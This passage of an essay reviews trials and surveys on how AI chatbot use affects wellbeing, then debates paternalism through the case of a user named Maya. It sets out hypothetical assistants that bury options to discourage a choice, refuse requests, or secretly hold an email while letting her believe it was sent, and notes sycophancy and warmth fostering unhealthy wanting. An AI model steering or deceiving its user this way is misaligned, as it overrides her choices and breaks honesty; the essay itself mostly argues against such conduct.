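People who followed the advice did better than people who ignored it, but this was just as true of advice about hobbies. People who are ready to change things may be more likely both to take advice and to feel better a few weeks later. Acting on almost any suggestion may also do people good, but this trial would have struggled to detect that. If following advice on any subject raised wellbeing by 0.11, the average in the advice groups would be only about 0.02 higher than in the hobby group, because only 16 more people in every hundred followed the advice.

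The result therefore rules out a large advantage for one conversation about a problem over one about a hobby. It can't show whether talking to GPT-4o is good for people in general, because all the participants talked to it.

Real assistants also have more information about their users than a form can provide. In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind had 992 people seek relationship advice on five consecutive days. Some talked to a model that had access to their earlier sessions, some to a model with a summary of a long survey about them, and some to a model that had neither.

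In the trial, people's views of the model's competence and usefulness, and how close they felt to it, changed more with repeated conversations than with personalisation. Personalisation affected what people disclosed and how they received advice. Seeking advice from AI could also change how willing people said they were to seek it from other people. The trial mainly studied closeness, reliance, disclosure and regret, so it shows how people came to treat the model, but not whether their relationships improved.

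### A month of daily conversation

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a 28-day study by the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI. The researchers had 981 people talk to ChatGPT, running on GPT-4o, for at least five minutes a day. They randomly assigned participants to text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice, and to personal topics, impersonal topics or topics of their own choice. They measured loneliness, contact with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and compulsive use. Loneliness is a painful feeling, so a hedonist would count it as bad for a person. Contact with other people fits better on an objective list of what is good for people, since it can fall without anybody minding.

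Over the month, people became very slightly less lonely and socialised slightly less. Every group used a chatbot, so the time of year could explain both changes. People who used voice ended up a little less lonely and less dependent than people who used text. People assigned to personal topics ended up a little lonelier but less dependent than people who chose their own.

All these comparisons hold constant the time people spent, so they leave out one way voice might affect people. The expressive voice led people to talk for longer, about 6.2 minutes a day against 4.4 for text, and longer use went with worse outcomes.

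Participants who talked longest each day ended the month lonelier, saw less of other people and depended more on the chatbot. Nobody had assigned them to talk longer, so this is a correlation. Fang and colleagues controlled for how lonely each person was at the start, which addresses the simplest alternative explanation, that lonely people talk more. But a breakup in the second week would probably make someone both lonelier and more talkative. A companion paper, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being* (2025), analysed more than 3 million ChatGPT conversations and surveyed over 4,000 users. Its data are much closer to ordinary use, but it has the same difficulty separating cause from effect.

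*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) randomly varied the assistant's warmth. The researchers identified a direction in the internal activity of Meta's Llama-3.1-70B that corresponds to seeking a relationship with the user. They made five versions of the model by adding or subtracting this direction in different amounts. The warmest version joked, claimed to have feelings and experiences, and took a personal interest in the user, while the coldest was formal and distant. Each of 2,028 UK adults talked to one version about either emotional matters or British politics for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks.

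Warmth had no detectable effect on people's emotional health, a score combining depression, anxiety and general wellbeing. The estimated effect was 0.00 standard deviations, with a margin of 0.05 either way. Warmth also had no detectable effect on loneliness and social connection. Letting the model remember earlier conversations had no detectable effect either, which casts some doubt on the small benefit of personalisation that Luettgau and colleagues found.

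The topic did matter slightly. People who discussed emotional matters finished the month with emotional health 0.06 standard deviations worse than people who discussed politics. Kirk and colleagues also compared both groups with 1,506 people who had just one conversation. Those who had discussed politics for a month were better off than this group, and those who had discussed their feelings were about the same. Perhaps the emotional conversations did no harm and the political ones helped. This comparison is weaker, though, because the researchers didn't randomly assign people to one conversation or a month of them.

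None of the three trials provides much evidence that discussing personal matters with a general-purpose chatbot does lasting good. But the participants were study volunteers, often working through set topics. Someone who opens an assistant at 1 a.m. because her father is ill has a reason to talk that most of them lacked, and could benefit more or be harmed more.

### Wanting it more and liking it less

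Psychologists distinguish liking an experience from wanting more of it. A smoker, for example, can crave cigarettes they no longer enjoy. People may likewise return to a product they don't enjoy, so return visits could mislead companies, which often treat them as a sign that a product is good for people. Kirk and colleagues tested this possibility.

In the first session, people rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth, the gap had shrunk to 4 points, partly because people found the warm versions less engaging over time and partly because they found the cold ones more so. Yet people with a warm version were about 6 points sadder when conversations ended, and at the end of the month they were about 6 points more eager to seek AI companionship in future. They felt less understood as the weeks went by, and they never found the warm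 versions more helpful than the cold ones.

The researchers then sorted people by how their own ratings had changed, using sadness at the end of conversations as the measure of wanting.

| | Came to want it more | Did not come to want it more |
|---|---|---|
| **Came to like it more** | 45.2% | 13.8% |
| **Came to like it less** | 23.0% | 18.1% |

For most people, liking the assistant and wanting it moved together. The worrying group is the 23% who wanted it more while liking it less. Kirk and colleagues estimate that one extra person joins this group for every 23 who get a warm version instead of a cold one. When the warm version also discusses emotional matters and the cold one discusses politics, they estimate one extra person for every 11.

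Sadness is an imperfect measure of unhealthy wanting. It rose mostly in the final week, when people were about to lose the assistant, and it is normal to be sad about losing something good. Excitement also fades in healthy friendships. Kirk and colleagues reply that people usually feel more understood as a friendship deepens, but that participants in the trial felt less understood over time and nobody's health improved. The trial also fixed how often people talked to the assistant, so it can't show whether those who wanted more would have used it more if they could.

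A hedonist would judge the assistant by how much people liked it, or by their moods, and conclude that the warm version's small advantage was wearing off. On the simplest desire theory, someone who wants more conversations and gets them keeps becoming better off. Many desire theorists would object that this person, like Parfit's addict, may not want to have this desire.

The gap matters for training because graders usually judge an assistant after a single exchange, when warmth is most appealing. People responded most strongly to moderate warmth and disliked the warmest version. Kirk and colleagues scored 100 models released from 2023 to 2025 and found that newer ones were warmer. The typical 2025 model was already warmer than the unmodified version of Llama, though less warm than the moderately warm version.

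Advice may have a similar problem. In a separate study of conversations with Claude, Anthropic looked for exchanges that might weaken people's control over their own lives. Many of these exchanges were about personal, emotionally charged decisions. Users tended to rate them favourably at the time, but poorly when they seemed to have acted on what Claude told them.

### Two weeks without an assistant

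Researchers can test how assistants affect people who already rely on them by taking the assistants away. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) recruited 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day. They randomly assigned 306 to give up AI assistants for two weeks and 319 to do so for one day, using software that blocked more than thirty popular assistants. Of the participants, 84% said they used ChatGPT most often for productivity, so few were using it mainly for company.

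Participants who gave up AI for two weeks became less lonely than the others, by 0.10 standard deviations. If loneliness scores follow a bell curve, about 54% of them would be less lonely than the average person in the other group, compared with 50% if giving up AI had no effect. They also met more people face to face and felt better supported, and the difference in socialising grew over the two weeks. Their working hours, mood and broader psychological wellbeing did not detectably change.

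In their written answers, 42% of the people who had given up AI for two weeks reported little or no change in their social lives. But 19% described seeking more contact with others, and 8% said they had asked people for help they would otherwise have got from an assistant. If Maya asks a colleague, instead of her assistant, what flats cost in the new city, the colleague may know less about rents, but the two of them might end up having lunch together.

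This is the best causal evidence here on whether people are better off with an assistant, and it is mildly unfavourable. However, participants knew which group they were in, and most outcomes were self-reported. They also had to agree to give up AI for $40 a week, which excludes anyone who couldn't bear to or whose job depended on it. Equal working hours don't show that people got as much done. People can also enjoy a fortnight without AI even if giving it up permanently would make their lives worse.

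Two weeks after the experiment ended, the people who had given up AI for longer were still 0.16 standard deviations less lonely than the others. They also felt more competent and more in control of their lives, though neither difference had been present when the experiment ended. Only 442 of the 625 participants answered this follow-up survey, so these results are less reliable.

The participants' behaviour afterwards is another reason not to equate use with benefit. Those who had gone without AI for two weeks reported using it less than the others did, but in the usage records that some participants shared, the difference was too small to distinguish from chance. People may return to a tool at much the same rate even after finding that they were less lonely without it. They might have good reasons, such as getting their work done, but their return alone wouldn't show that the tool had been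 good for their social lives.

### People who already use one

Trials last weeks, so evidence about longer periods comes from surveys. Anthropic's *Wellbeing and AI use* (2026) compared the wellbeing of about 2,000 Claude users with how they used AI. It found that wellbeing was more closely linked to how people approached AI than to how much they used Claude.

According to 虎嗅网's *有了AI之后，你过得更好了吗？* (2026), a long summary of the report on the Chinese news site Huxiu, Anthropic surveyed 2,192 users in March 2026 and reached 624 of them again in September. The survey asked about satisfaction with life, competence, relationships and self-knowledge, meaning how well people knew their own views and the reasons for them. Another Chinese account, 凤凰网's *Anthropic甩出重磅报告！用了Claude半年，有人觉得自己变傻了？* (2026), traces the measures to self-determination theory, the psychological theory that people need autonomy,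 competence and connection with others. That makes the survey's measures closer to an objective list than the trials' measures are, though the survey also includes life satisfaction.

Time spent on Claude.ai, days of use and number of conversations had almost no relationship with any of the four measures. Even the heaviest 5% of users didn't score clearly lower, though that group was small. What did go with higher scores was deliberate use, meaning that people felt they had chosen to use AI and could control how much they did. (In March, 38% said they sometimes used it out of habit and not because they needed it.)

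| Measure | Correlation with deliberate use |
|---|---|
| Self-knowledge | 0.36 |
| Relationships | 0.29 |
| Competence | 0.21 |
| Life satisfaction | 0.17 |

A correlation of 0.36 accounts for about 13% of the differences between people, and one of 0.17 for about 3%. Some people also rate everything highly, and adjusting for this weakened the links with competence and life satisfaction. Causation may also run the other way. Anthropic suggests that people who know what they want find it easier to decide when to use AI, and that people who feel cut off from others may open an assistant without thinking when they could have asked a friend. So the survey doesn't show that Maya would be happier if she used her assistant more deliberately, though that would be easy to try.

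Over the six months, only competence changed clearly, falling from 4.21 to 4.12 out of 5. Among 18- to 24-year-olds, it fell by 0.27. People whose use of Claude had grown did not report a larger fall, and according to 凤凰网 they reported a slight rise. September is also when many young people start a course or a job and feel like beginners. The survey had no comparison group of non-users, so it can't separate the effect of AI from the effect of these new starts.

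*Functional outcomes and naturalistic engagement with a purpose-built conversational AI* (Van Swearingen, Hull and colleagues, 2026) reports improvements over four weeks among 1,284 new users of Ash, a chatbot that the company Slingshot AI built specifically for mental health support. Average life satisfaction rose from 4.96 to 5.46 out of 10 and sleep quality from 4.38 to 5.02. Users were also happier with their relationships and left home on 5.10 days a week, up from 4.83. The researchers found no change in how strongly users believed that they had special abilities, a possible sign of harm from flattery.

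These gains are larger than any in the trials, but the Ash study had no comparison group. People tend to download a mental health app when things are going badly, and many would have felt better a month later anyway. The study also included only people who answered the questions in week four, and those who found Ash useless had probably stopped using it. Three of the four researchers work for Slingshot AI.

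People who used Ash on more days improved slightly more, but the number of active days explained only about 1% of the differences in their later life satisfaction. More use may do more good, or people who are getting better may find it easier to keep up a habit. The typical user spent about 39 hours with Ash in four weeks. On a list theory of wellbeing, whether that time was good for them depends partly on what it replaced.

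### The studies side by side

| Study | What it compared | AI and length | Main result for wellbeing | Closest theory behind the measures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Luettgau and colleagues | Random: personal advice or hobby chat | GPT-4o, one conversation, follow-up after 2–3 weeks | No lasting difference | Mostly hedonism |
| Fang and colleagues | Random: voice or text, and topic. Not random: time spent | GPT-4o, 4 weeks | Heavier users lonelier | Hedonism, with social contact from a list |
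| Kirk and colleagues | Random: warmth, topic and memory | Llama 3.1, 4 weeks | No benefit from warmth | Hedonism, with social contact from a list |
| Zhao and colleagues | Random: two weeks or one day without AI | Their usual assistants, follow-up 2 weeks later | Less lonely without AI, mood unchanged | Hedonism, with social contact from a list |
| Anthropic | Nothing random | Claude, 6 months | Better scores with deliberate use | Life satisfaction and an objective list |
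| Van Swearingen and colleagues | No comparison group | Ash, 4 weeks | Small gains | Life satisfaction and an objective list |

The three trials that gave people a chatbot to talk to all used models from 2024, which are well behind today's. Better models might give better advice, or be better at holding people's attention. How models talk to people can also change quickly. In Anthropic's survey, the share of conversations with marked sycophancy fell between the spring and September from 8% to 1% among women, and from 2.6% to 0.5% among men. Kirk and colleagues' findings on liking and wanting may hold for longer, since they depend on how people react to warmth as well as on what a particular model can do.

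Of the randomised studies in the table, only Zhao and colleagues' experiment tested assistants people had already chosen. None of the randomised studies followed people for more than about five weeks, but Maya's lease in the new city would last at least six months.

### What a null result leaves open

Several trials found that the assistant made no difference to mood or general wellbeing. Some of them would probably have found this even if the advice was good. In the survey data from 64 countries, losing a job or getting married changed life satisfaction by only about 0.4 points out of ten, and 20 minutes with a chatbot is unlikely to have nearly as large an effect.

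A large benefit also has little effect on the average if few users receive it. Suppose an assistant persuades one user in 200 to see a doctor in time to prevent a 4-point drop in their life satisfaction. The average gain across all users is 0.02 points, which a trial with a few thousand people would be too small to detect.

A third reason is that the theories of wellbeing disagree about cases like Maya's sad Saturdays with her father. If her assistant persuaded her to keep them up, researchers running a trial might find her mood and sleep worse three weeks later and count the advice as a small failure, while a list theorist could count it as a success.

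If two people feel the same, their mood scores also won't show that one got the job she had wanted for years and the other didn't. Researchers could ask people at the start what they most want to change, then check later whether it changed and whether they are glad.

The combined score that Luettgau and colleagues used makes a benefit even harder to detect, because it measures what many questionnaires have in common. If advice improved only one part of people's lives, much of that improvement would not show up in the score.

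Developers still have no grounds to claim benefits that nobody has measured, and the same gaps in measurement can hide harm. A person who feels as cheerful as ever may have stopped calling a friend, or may be content because an assistant has told her something false. In Anthropic's survey, people who had handed a skill over to AI, or felt one fading, didn't rate their overall competence clearly lower than other respondents rated theirs. Anthropic suspects that they may be counting what they can do with AI as part of their own competence. A hedonist might see no problem as long as the AI keeps working, but a list theorist who values developed abilities would want to know what people can do without it, which the survey didn't test.

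Besides using a better mood scale, a trial that could inform Maya's choice would therefore have to follow people for a year or more after a large decision, record what they had wanted before it, and look at things they might not notice or report, such as how often they saw their families.

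## When may an assistant act on its own view of what is good for the user?

Suppose Maya decides to take the job, and her assistant predicts that she will regret it. The assistant may have good grounds for this prediction, though no trial has followed people long enough after such a decision to show how much to trust it. The assistant could tell her what it thinks and do nothing more. It could also try to discourage her by putting the best flats at the bottom of a long message, or by not reminding her of the deadline for accepting.

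Burying the flats would be paternalism. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Paternalism*, the philosopher Gerald Dworkin defines it as interfering with a person's liberty or autonomy, without their consent, only because you believe it will be good for them. A plain warning isn't paternalism, because it doesn't interfere with the user's liberty or autonomy.

The case for steering Maya has four steps:

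1. People sometimes choose against their own good.
2. An assistant can sometimes tell when they are doing so.
3. Steering them would then leave them better off.
4. So the assistant should steer them.

The first step, that people don't always choose in their own best interest, is the easiest to accept. In *Libertarian Paternalism*, Thaler and Sunstein (2003) call the opposite view obviously false. They describe a study in which employees compared the retirement income they could expect from three investment portfolios, without knowing that one was their own and another was the median choice of their colleagues. Only 20% preferred their own to the median one. This is good evidence because the employees judged by their own standards. Thaler and Sunstein also point out that 61% of Americans were overweight or obese, but this is weaker evidence, since some people may know the risks and think the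 food is worth them.

### Would the assistant know better?

John Stuart Mill argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that even the most ordinary person knows their own feelings and circumstances far better than anyone else can. Outsiders have to rely on general assumptions, which may be false or may not apply to the particular person.

This argument is weaker when an assistant can read Maya's bank statements, calendar and messages, because the assistant may well know better than she does what she will spend on rent. Sunstein (2026) argues in *Liberal AI* that AI "Choice Engines" could make up for people's biases and lack of information while leaving them free to choose, though he accepts that badly informed or self-interested designers could misuse them.

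But it isn't enough for the assistant to be right more often than the user, because steering only matters when they disagree. Suppose Maya picks the better of two options 80% of the time, the assistant picks it 85% of the time, and their mistakes are unrelated. In 17% of cases only the assistant is right, and in 12% only Maya is. The assistant is therefore wrong in 41% of their disagreements. If Maya picks the better option 90% of the time, the assistant is wrong in 61% of their disagreements.

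An assistant could do better by steering only when it is very confident, provided its confidence is a good guide to its accuracy. The earlier test on 64 countries gives some reason for doubt, because language models made their largest errors about the least satisfied people, who probably have the most to gain from good steering.

### Mistakes of fact and considered aims

Mill gave the example of a person about to cross a damaged bridge. In Dworkin's version, the person speaks only Japanese, so nobody can explain the danger. Soft paternalists would hold the person back long enough to find out whether they know about the damage, then let them cross if they know and still want to. Hard paternalists think it is sometimes right to stop them anyway. The philosopher Joel Feinberg's version of soft paternalism allows others to step in when someone isn't acting fully voluntarily, to give them information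 or point out faulty reasoning. If the person then makes a voluntary choice, others must respect it.

If Maya hasn't looked up the rent, she is like the person on the bridge who doesn't know it is damaged, and the assistant should tell her about the rent even if she didn't ask. Since they share a language, the assistant will rarely need to do more than tell her. If she knows about the rent, the long hours and her father's prognosis and still wants to run a team, stopping her would be hard paternalism.

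People can be mistaken about more than facts. In *Internal and External Paternalism*, Ben-Moshe asks whether a person is wrong by a standard in their own outlook, or that of their ideal self, or only by someone else's standard. Suppose Maya cares most about being with her father in his last year, and takes the job because she believes she can visit every weekend, although the trains make that impossible. She is mistaken by her own standard, but if the assistant merely thinks she undervalues friendship, it is judging her by its own.

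It is often unclear which standard is being applied. In a reply to Sunstein, the Cosmos Institute's *Brave New Nudge* argues that a system which decides what counts as a bias also decides what the person "really" wants. Maya may prefer money now to a bigger pension because she is short-sighted, or because she has seen relatives die before they could retire. As with her chats at 1 a.m., the choice alone doesn't show which reason applies.

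It can also be hard to tell whether a choice is voluntary. *Situating Vulnerability* (2026) notes that someone under coercion may state a decision firmly, and that someone who has gradually handed their judgement to an assistant may be content. It recommends looking at how the person reached the decision, including whether they had real alternatives and reasons of their own.

Some people don't yet have a considered aim for an assistant to respect or override. *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (2026) points out that a person choosing a direction in life may still be learning what that future would mean. Maya has never run a team, so an assistant could suggest that she spend a few days with the new team before she answers. That would help her whichever way she leans.

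### What choosing does for the chooser

Steering Maya to the better option may not make her better off, even if the assistant is right about which option is better. Mill thought a person's own way of laying out their life is best "because it is his own mode", not because it is the best in itself. On this view, choosing for oneself is part of living well. If staying would make Maya 10 units better off than moving, but having someone else settle the matter would make her 15 units worse off, then steering her to stay would leave her 5 units worse off than if she had chosen to move.

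Whether losing autonomy is in itself bad for Maya depends on the theory of wellbeing. An objective list can include autonomy, and a desire theorist would count it if Maya wants to decide for herself. For a hedonist, only her feelings matter, so it would be better to steer her secretly than openly, because she can't resent steering she doesn't notice. Many people will take this as a reason to doubt hedonism.

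Mill also thought that judgement, like a muscle, grows stronger with use. The Cosmos Institute essay builds on this, arguing that someone who accepts good recommendations for ten years can still reject the next one, but may no longer be able to tell whether they should. It cites a study in which high-school students using ChatGPT scored 48% higher on practice work and 17% lower on a later exam without it. The study gives reason to worry about learning, but it doesn't show that people's judgement about jobs or families fades in the same way.

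These arguments don't rule out paternalism altogether. In a separate 1972 essay, *Paternalism*, Dworkin argues that Mill's appeal to good consequences creates only a presumption against interfering, and that even his appeal to free choice permits some interference. For example, Mill would not let people sell themselves into slavery, because that would end their freedom to choose.

It also doesn't follow that an assistant should steer users whenever doing so would benefit them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes doing good to people at their request or with their consent from doing good to them against their will. Followers of Immanuel Kant go further and object to overriding a competent adult's decision, even a bad one.

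### Does every default steer?

Thaler and Sunstein reply that nobody can avoid steering people's choices. A cafeteria manager has to put some food first, and people tend to take what comes first. The manager could arrange the food to make customers healthier, to make them as fat as possible, or at random, and few people would recommend the last two. Pension plans pose the same problem. When one employer enrolled new staff automatically and let them opt out, initial participation rose from 49% to 86%.

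Making everyone choose doesn't avoid the problem either, since that is also a decision about how to arrange their options. Sunstein (2017), in *Forcing People to Choose Is Paternalistic*, notes that people often don't want to choose. If Maya asks her assistant to just pick a flat and it insists on asking ten questions about her values, it overrides her wishes to protect her autonomy.

Koralus (2025), in *The Philosophic Turn for AI Agents*, makes several objections:

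- **Presentation often makes little difference.** Researchers have to work hard to find ways of wording a choice that reliably change it, and one analysis found no evidence that nudges work after correcting for unpublished failures.
- **Every choice has a setting, but not every setting has a designer.** Many old cities grew up without a planner, and nothing is gained by calling them planned.
- **Doing and allowing are different.** Sunstein doubts that distinction, but a liberal government needs it, because there are many things it must leave alone.

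The comparison with old cities fits assistants well. Maya's assistant may have picked up the habit of mentioning salary before family in training, without anyone deciding that it should. But if the developer finds out that the order changes what people do, keeping it becomes a decision too. Thaler and Sunstein are therefore right that an assistant will sometimes influence Maya whatever it does.

This is a reason to arrange a reply carefully, but not to push Maya towards a particular life. Thaler and Sunstein recognise the difference. They defend putting the desserts in another room, which the manager could easily avoid doing, on the separate ground that some diners would welcome help resisting temptation. That argument depends on what the diners want, so the assistant would need to know whether Maya wants such help.

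They also suggest judging a default by how few people opt out. That test is reasonable for a pension plan but poor for an assistant that people have stopped questioning.

Another objection is that some nudges work only while people don't notice them. A picture of a pair of eyes above an office coffee machine made staff pay more often, and most of those questioned had not noticed it or had not connected it with paying. But telling people about a nudge may not weaken it much. In a study of end-of-life care, defaults worked just as well when people were told that the researchers had chosen the default because defaults usually work. An assistant could likewise tell Maya that it has put her father first because she once called him her priority.

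### One adviser for many millions

An uncle who thinks everyone should take the better-paid job misleads a few relatives, but an assistant with the same leaning could mislead people in every country where it operates. In the study of paired life stories described earlier, about 20% of people preferred the life that most others would reject. If one assistant steered ten million people facing a choice like that to the popular option, it would steer about two million of them away from the life they preferred.

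A shared adviser can do harm even if it is more accurate than the advisers it replaces. *When Shippers Become Algorithms* (2026) describes a result by Kleinberg and Raghavan that when many decision makers adopt the same algorithm, they can end up worse off even if it beats every alternative each of them had, because they all make the same mistakes. The same could happen with second opinions. If two human advisers are each wrong 10% of the time, independently of each other, both will be wrong about 1% of the time. Now suppose Maya consults an assistant that is wrong only 5% of the time, and her friend consults the same assistant before advising her. If the friend repeats the assistant's mistakes, both will be wrong 5% of the time, which is five times as often as the two human advisers, even though each adviser's error rate has halved.

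Mill worried about pressure on people to live alike, because a way of living that keeps one person healthy and alert can crush another. Cautious advice can create this pressure too, since an assistant that always declines to take sides influences millions of people in the same way. *Recognition Without Authorization* (2026) compares language models' advice with an online community's and finds that the models hedge most on topics such as abuse and controlling behaviour, where the community is most inclined to tell people to leave.

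How similar people's lives become will depend on which decisions they hand over to assistants. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Monoculture* (2026) found that AI made the code in programming contests more alike, while the strategies behind it stayed varied. If people set their own aims and let the assistant draw up the budget, millions of budgets might look similar while the lives they support remain quite different. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Hedden and Raghavan (2026) doubt that relying on one algorithm makes it more likely that the same people get shut out everywhere, and find that considerations of agency count both for and against it. A developer can also correct an assistant's mistake for every user at once, which nobody can do for the advice people get from relatives.

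Steering is harder to correct when nobody can see it. Everyone in a cafeteria sees the same counter and can complain about it. Maya sees only the replies she gets, which differ from other people's partly because the assistant has adapted them to her. Sunstein wants officials to be open about how they arrange choices, but if an assistant announced only that it promotes wellbeing, Maya still wouldn't know whether it had moved a flat down the list tonight.

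The case for steering people also weakens as their needs differ more. Sunstein (2026) argues in *Paternalism after behavioral economics* that mandates and bans make most sense when nearly everyone makes mistakes, that nudges often do better when people differ, and that leaving people alone makes sense when they differ and are well informed and unbiased. Nearly everyone might overlook the interest rate on a loan, but people who move for work or stay for a parent have very different reasons, so steering them all one way would be much harder to defend.

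### Guidance that the user has authorised

Laukkonen and colleagues, who include Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic staff writing in a personal capacity, propose a way to help people live well without imposing an idea of the good life on them. They call preventing harm "negative alignment" and think it is necessary but incomplete, much as a doctor should promote health as well as prevent disease. "Positive alignment" would add active support for flourishing.

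They think flourishing depends on how pleasure, fulfilled desires, objective goods and the development of human capacities interact, rather than on any one alone. Courage, for example, may help someone achieve a worthwhile goal, which then brings satisfaction and happiness. This is true of many lives, but it doesn't help much when the elements conflict, as they do for Maya. They do add that a flourishing life can include struggle and even suffering, so an assistant that followed their view wouldn't drop her Saturdays with her father just because they make her sad.

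Their answer to the objection of paternalism depends on who sets the goal. In "consented guidance", a user authorises the assistant to help align their immediate actions with their own deeper goals. In "technocratic imposition", someone else defines or enforces those goals. They compare good guidance to a lawyer's advice, which draws on greater knowledge but leaves the final choice to the client. A user who wants an assistant that only obeys could have that instead.

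This is a good answer because it means the interference no longer meets Dworkin's condition of being without consent. It also suits a system with millions of users, since they can authorise different things. But a setting that is on by default doesn't provide real consent, and neither does the agreement of someone whose goals the assistant has spent a year shaping. Consent can also be too vague. If Maya once asked for help to "live well", the assistant could claim her permission for almost any interference.

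Laukkonen and colleagues want models to resist, when necessary, short-term preferences that conflict with a user's stated long-term goals. They leave open when such resistance would unjustifiably infringe on the user's liberty.

### When Maya asks to cancel

In January, Maya tells her assistant to refuse if she ever asks it to cancel a Saturday with her father. In October, she asks it to cancel one.

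She could make the October request for very different reasons, so it is not necessarily a passing impulse, and her January instruction is not necessarily her real goal.

| Why she asks | Does it fit what she meant in January? | What the assistant should do |
|---|---|---|
| She is tired and dreads the visit | Yes, this is the case she foresaw | Remind her of her reasons and decline |
| She has flu and could infect him | No | Cancel, and offer to set up a call |
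| He wants a quiet weekend | No | Cancel |
| After weeks of thought, she believes the visits upset them both | No, she has changed her mind | Check that she means it, then end the arrangement |

The assistant can't tell these cases apart without asking, so it should ask before it refuses. If she admits that she is just tired, it can decline, as she wanted. She can still ring her father herself, so the refusal adds only a little effort, like having to walk to another room for dessert.

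Refusing would be more serious if she couldn't easily get around it, for example because the assistant controlled the only account that could change her booking. *When History Overrides Intent* (2026) argues that having the final say over an assistant's output doesn't by itself give a user control over what the assistant then does. The paper therefore examines whether people can revise an earlier instruction and keep authority over how the assistant carries it out.

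A commitment can work even when people can easily leave it. In a pension plan called Save More Tomorrow, which Thaler and Sunstein describe, employees agree that their savings rate will rise with each pay increase, and they can leave at any time. At the first company to use it, employees who joined raised their savings from 3.5% to 11.6% of their pay in a little over two years, and very few dropped out. The participants had volunteered, so they were probably keener to save than their colleagues.

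In January, Maya and her assistant could have agreed on a way for her to end the arrangement. For example, she could cancel at any time, but the cancellation would take effect 24 hours later. That would stop most cancellations she made when tired on a Friday night and still let her change her mind. Without a way to end it, they would be assuming that her judgment in January was better than it could ever be later, even though she may have made the promise in a panic after her father fell.

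Maya's father also has an interest in the visit. If the assistant refused for his sake, that wouldn't be paternalism towards Maya, and her permission wouldn't settle whether the refusal was right.

### Informing, challenging, refusing and acting without telling

An assistant that disagrees with Maya can give her facts, argue with her, decline to help, or act without her knowledge. The positions discussed so far are mostly about governments and other people, but they extend to assistants roughly as follows.

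| Position | Inform | Challenge | Refuse | Act without telling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mill | Yes, even unasked | Yes | Only if she can easily manage without it | No |
| Soft paternalism | Yes | Yes | Until it is clear that she knows the facts and means it | Only if it can't ask her in time |
| Thaler and Sunstein | Yes | Yes | No, though it may make an option less convenient | Only by setting defaults, and the practice must be public |
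| Laukkonen and colleagues | Yes | Yes | If she has authorised it | No |
| Hard paternalism | Yes | Yes | If the harm is serious enough | Sometimes, if the benefit is large enough |

All five positions allow an assistant to inform and challenge Maya, so it can do a good deal for her before anyone needs to settle the dispute about paternalism. Mill even thought others may press advice on someone who doesn't want it, as long as that person remains the "final judge".

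An assistant can challenge a user by asking a question. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), which classifies how assistants respond to users, gives the example "What matters most to you here?" Koralus similarly wants AI to help people inquire, as Socrates did, instead of arranging their choices for them. Questions can also steer people. For example, asking Maya who will visit her father draws her attention to him and away from her career. But she can see the question and say that it misses the point. If she asks what the assistant would do, it should tell her and give its reasons, because another question would withhold the help she asked for.

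Refusing a user's request puts more pressure on her than secretly acting against it, but she knows about a refusal and can argue or go elsewhere. Suppose she tells the assistant at 1 a.m. to email her resignation. It could hold the email until eight and let her believe it had been sent. Or it could tell her it would rather wait until eight, but send the email now if she confirms. Both protect her from an impulse she may regret, but the first deceives her. Dworkin regards a lie told for someone's own good as wrong unless weightier reasons justify it, and here the honest option does nearly as much good.

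The case for acting before asking the user is strongest when someone's life is at risk and there is no time to ask. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that we would agree in advance to short-term interventions to prevent suicide, because we know we are all subject to depression. Even then, the assistant could tell the person what it had done as soon as they were safe.

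## How could an assistant be built while people disagree about the good life?

Even an assistant that only informs and challenges people has to judge which facts are worth mentioning and which choices look like mistakes. Its developer has to choose what to train it towards without waiting for philosophers to agree on what wellbeing is.

A developer has at least four options. It could build in several theories of wellbeing and weigh them. It could treat the user's good as an unknown and give the assistant a reason to ask about it. It could train the assistant on how people's lives turn out weeks or months later. Or it could give up modelling wellbeing and hold the assistant to the standards of its role, much as we hold a lawyer to the standards of the profession.

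### Weighing several theories

In *Moral Uncertainty*, MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020) ask what people should do when they don't know which ethical theory is true. Their main answer is to treat this like any other uncertainty. A person would give each theory a probability, score every option under every theory, and pick the option with the highest average score, weighted by the theories' probabilities.

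They think similar reasoning applies to a person's own good. In one of their cases, Charlie firmly believes in hedonism but gives some credence to an objective list theory. An experience machine would make Charlie's life slightly more pleasant, but Charlie would lose all real friendship and achievement. They argue that Charlie shouldn't plug in, even if hedonism is true, because the extra pleasure isn't worth the risk.

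Now suppose Maya's new employer offers her a six-month trial, during which she can keep her flat. These are invented scores out of 10 for each option.

| Option | Hedonism | Desire theory | Objective list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take the job | 4 | 9 | 4 |
| Stay | 7 | 3 | 7 |
| Six-month trial | 6 | 7 | 6 |

Hedonism and the list give the same scores here, so only the probability of desire theory matters. Call it p. The average scores are:

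- **Take the job:** 4 + 5p
- **Stay:** 7 − 4p
- **Six-month trial:** 6 + p

The trial is best when p is between 0.2 and 0.5. Below that range Maya should stay, and above it she should take the job. The trial isn't the best option on any of the three theories, but it isn't bad on any of them.

Simpler rules never pick that option. Suppose desire theory has a probability of 40% and the other two theories have 30% each. An assistant that follows the likeliest theory tells Maya to take the job. One that picks the option most likely to be best tells her to stay, because the other two theories both favour staying and have a combined probability of 60%. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* objects that both rules ignore how much is at stake on each theory. The first rule also depends on how we count theories. If we split desire theory into a simple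 and an informed version with 20% each, the other two theories become the likeliest, and the assistant tells her to stay.

Averaging avoids these problems, but it assumes that a point on one theory's scale is worth the same as a point on another's. It is hard to see what could make that true, since one scale measures how Maya's year feels and another how far she gets what she wants. With p at 0.4, the trial scores 6.4 and the job 6.0. But if a point of desire satisfaction is worth two points on the other scales, taking the job scores highest, and if it is worth a quarter of a point, staying does.

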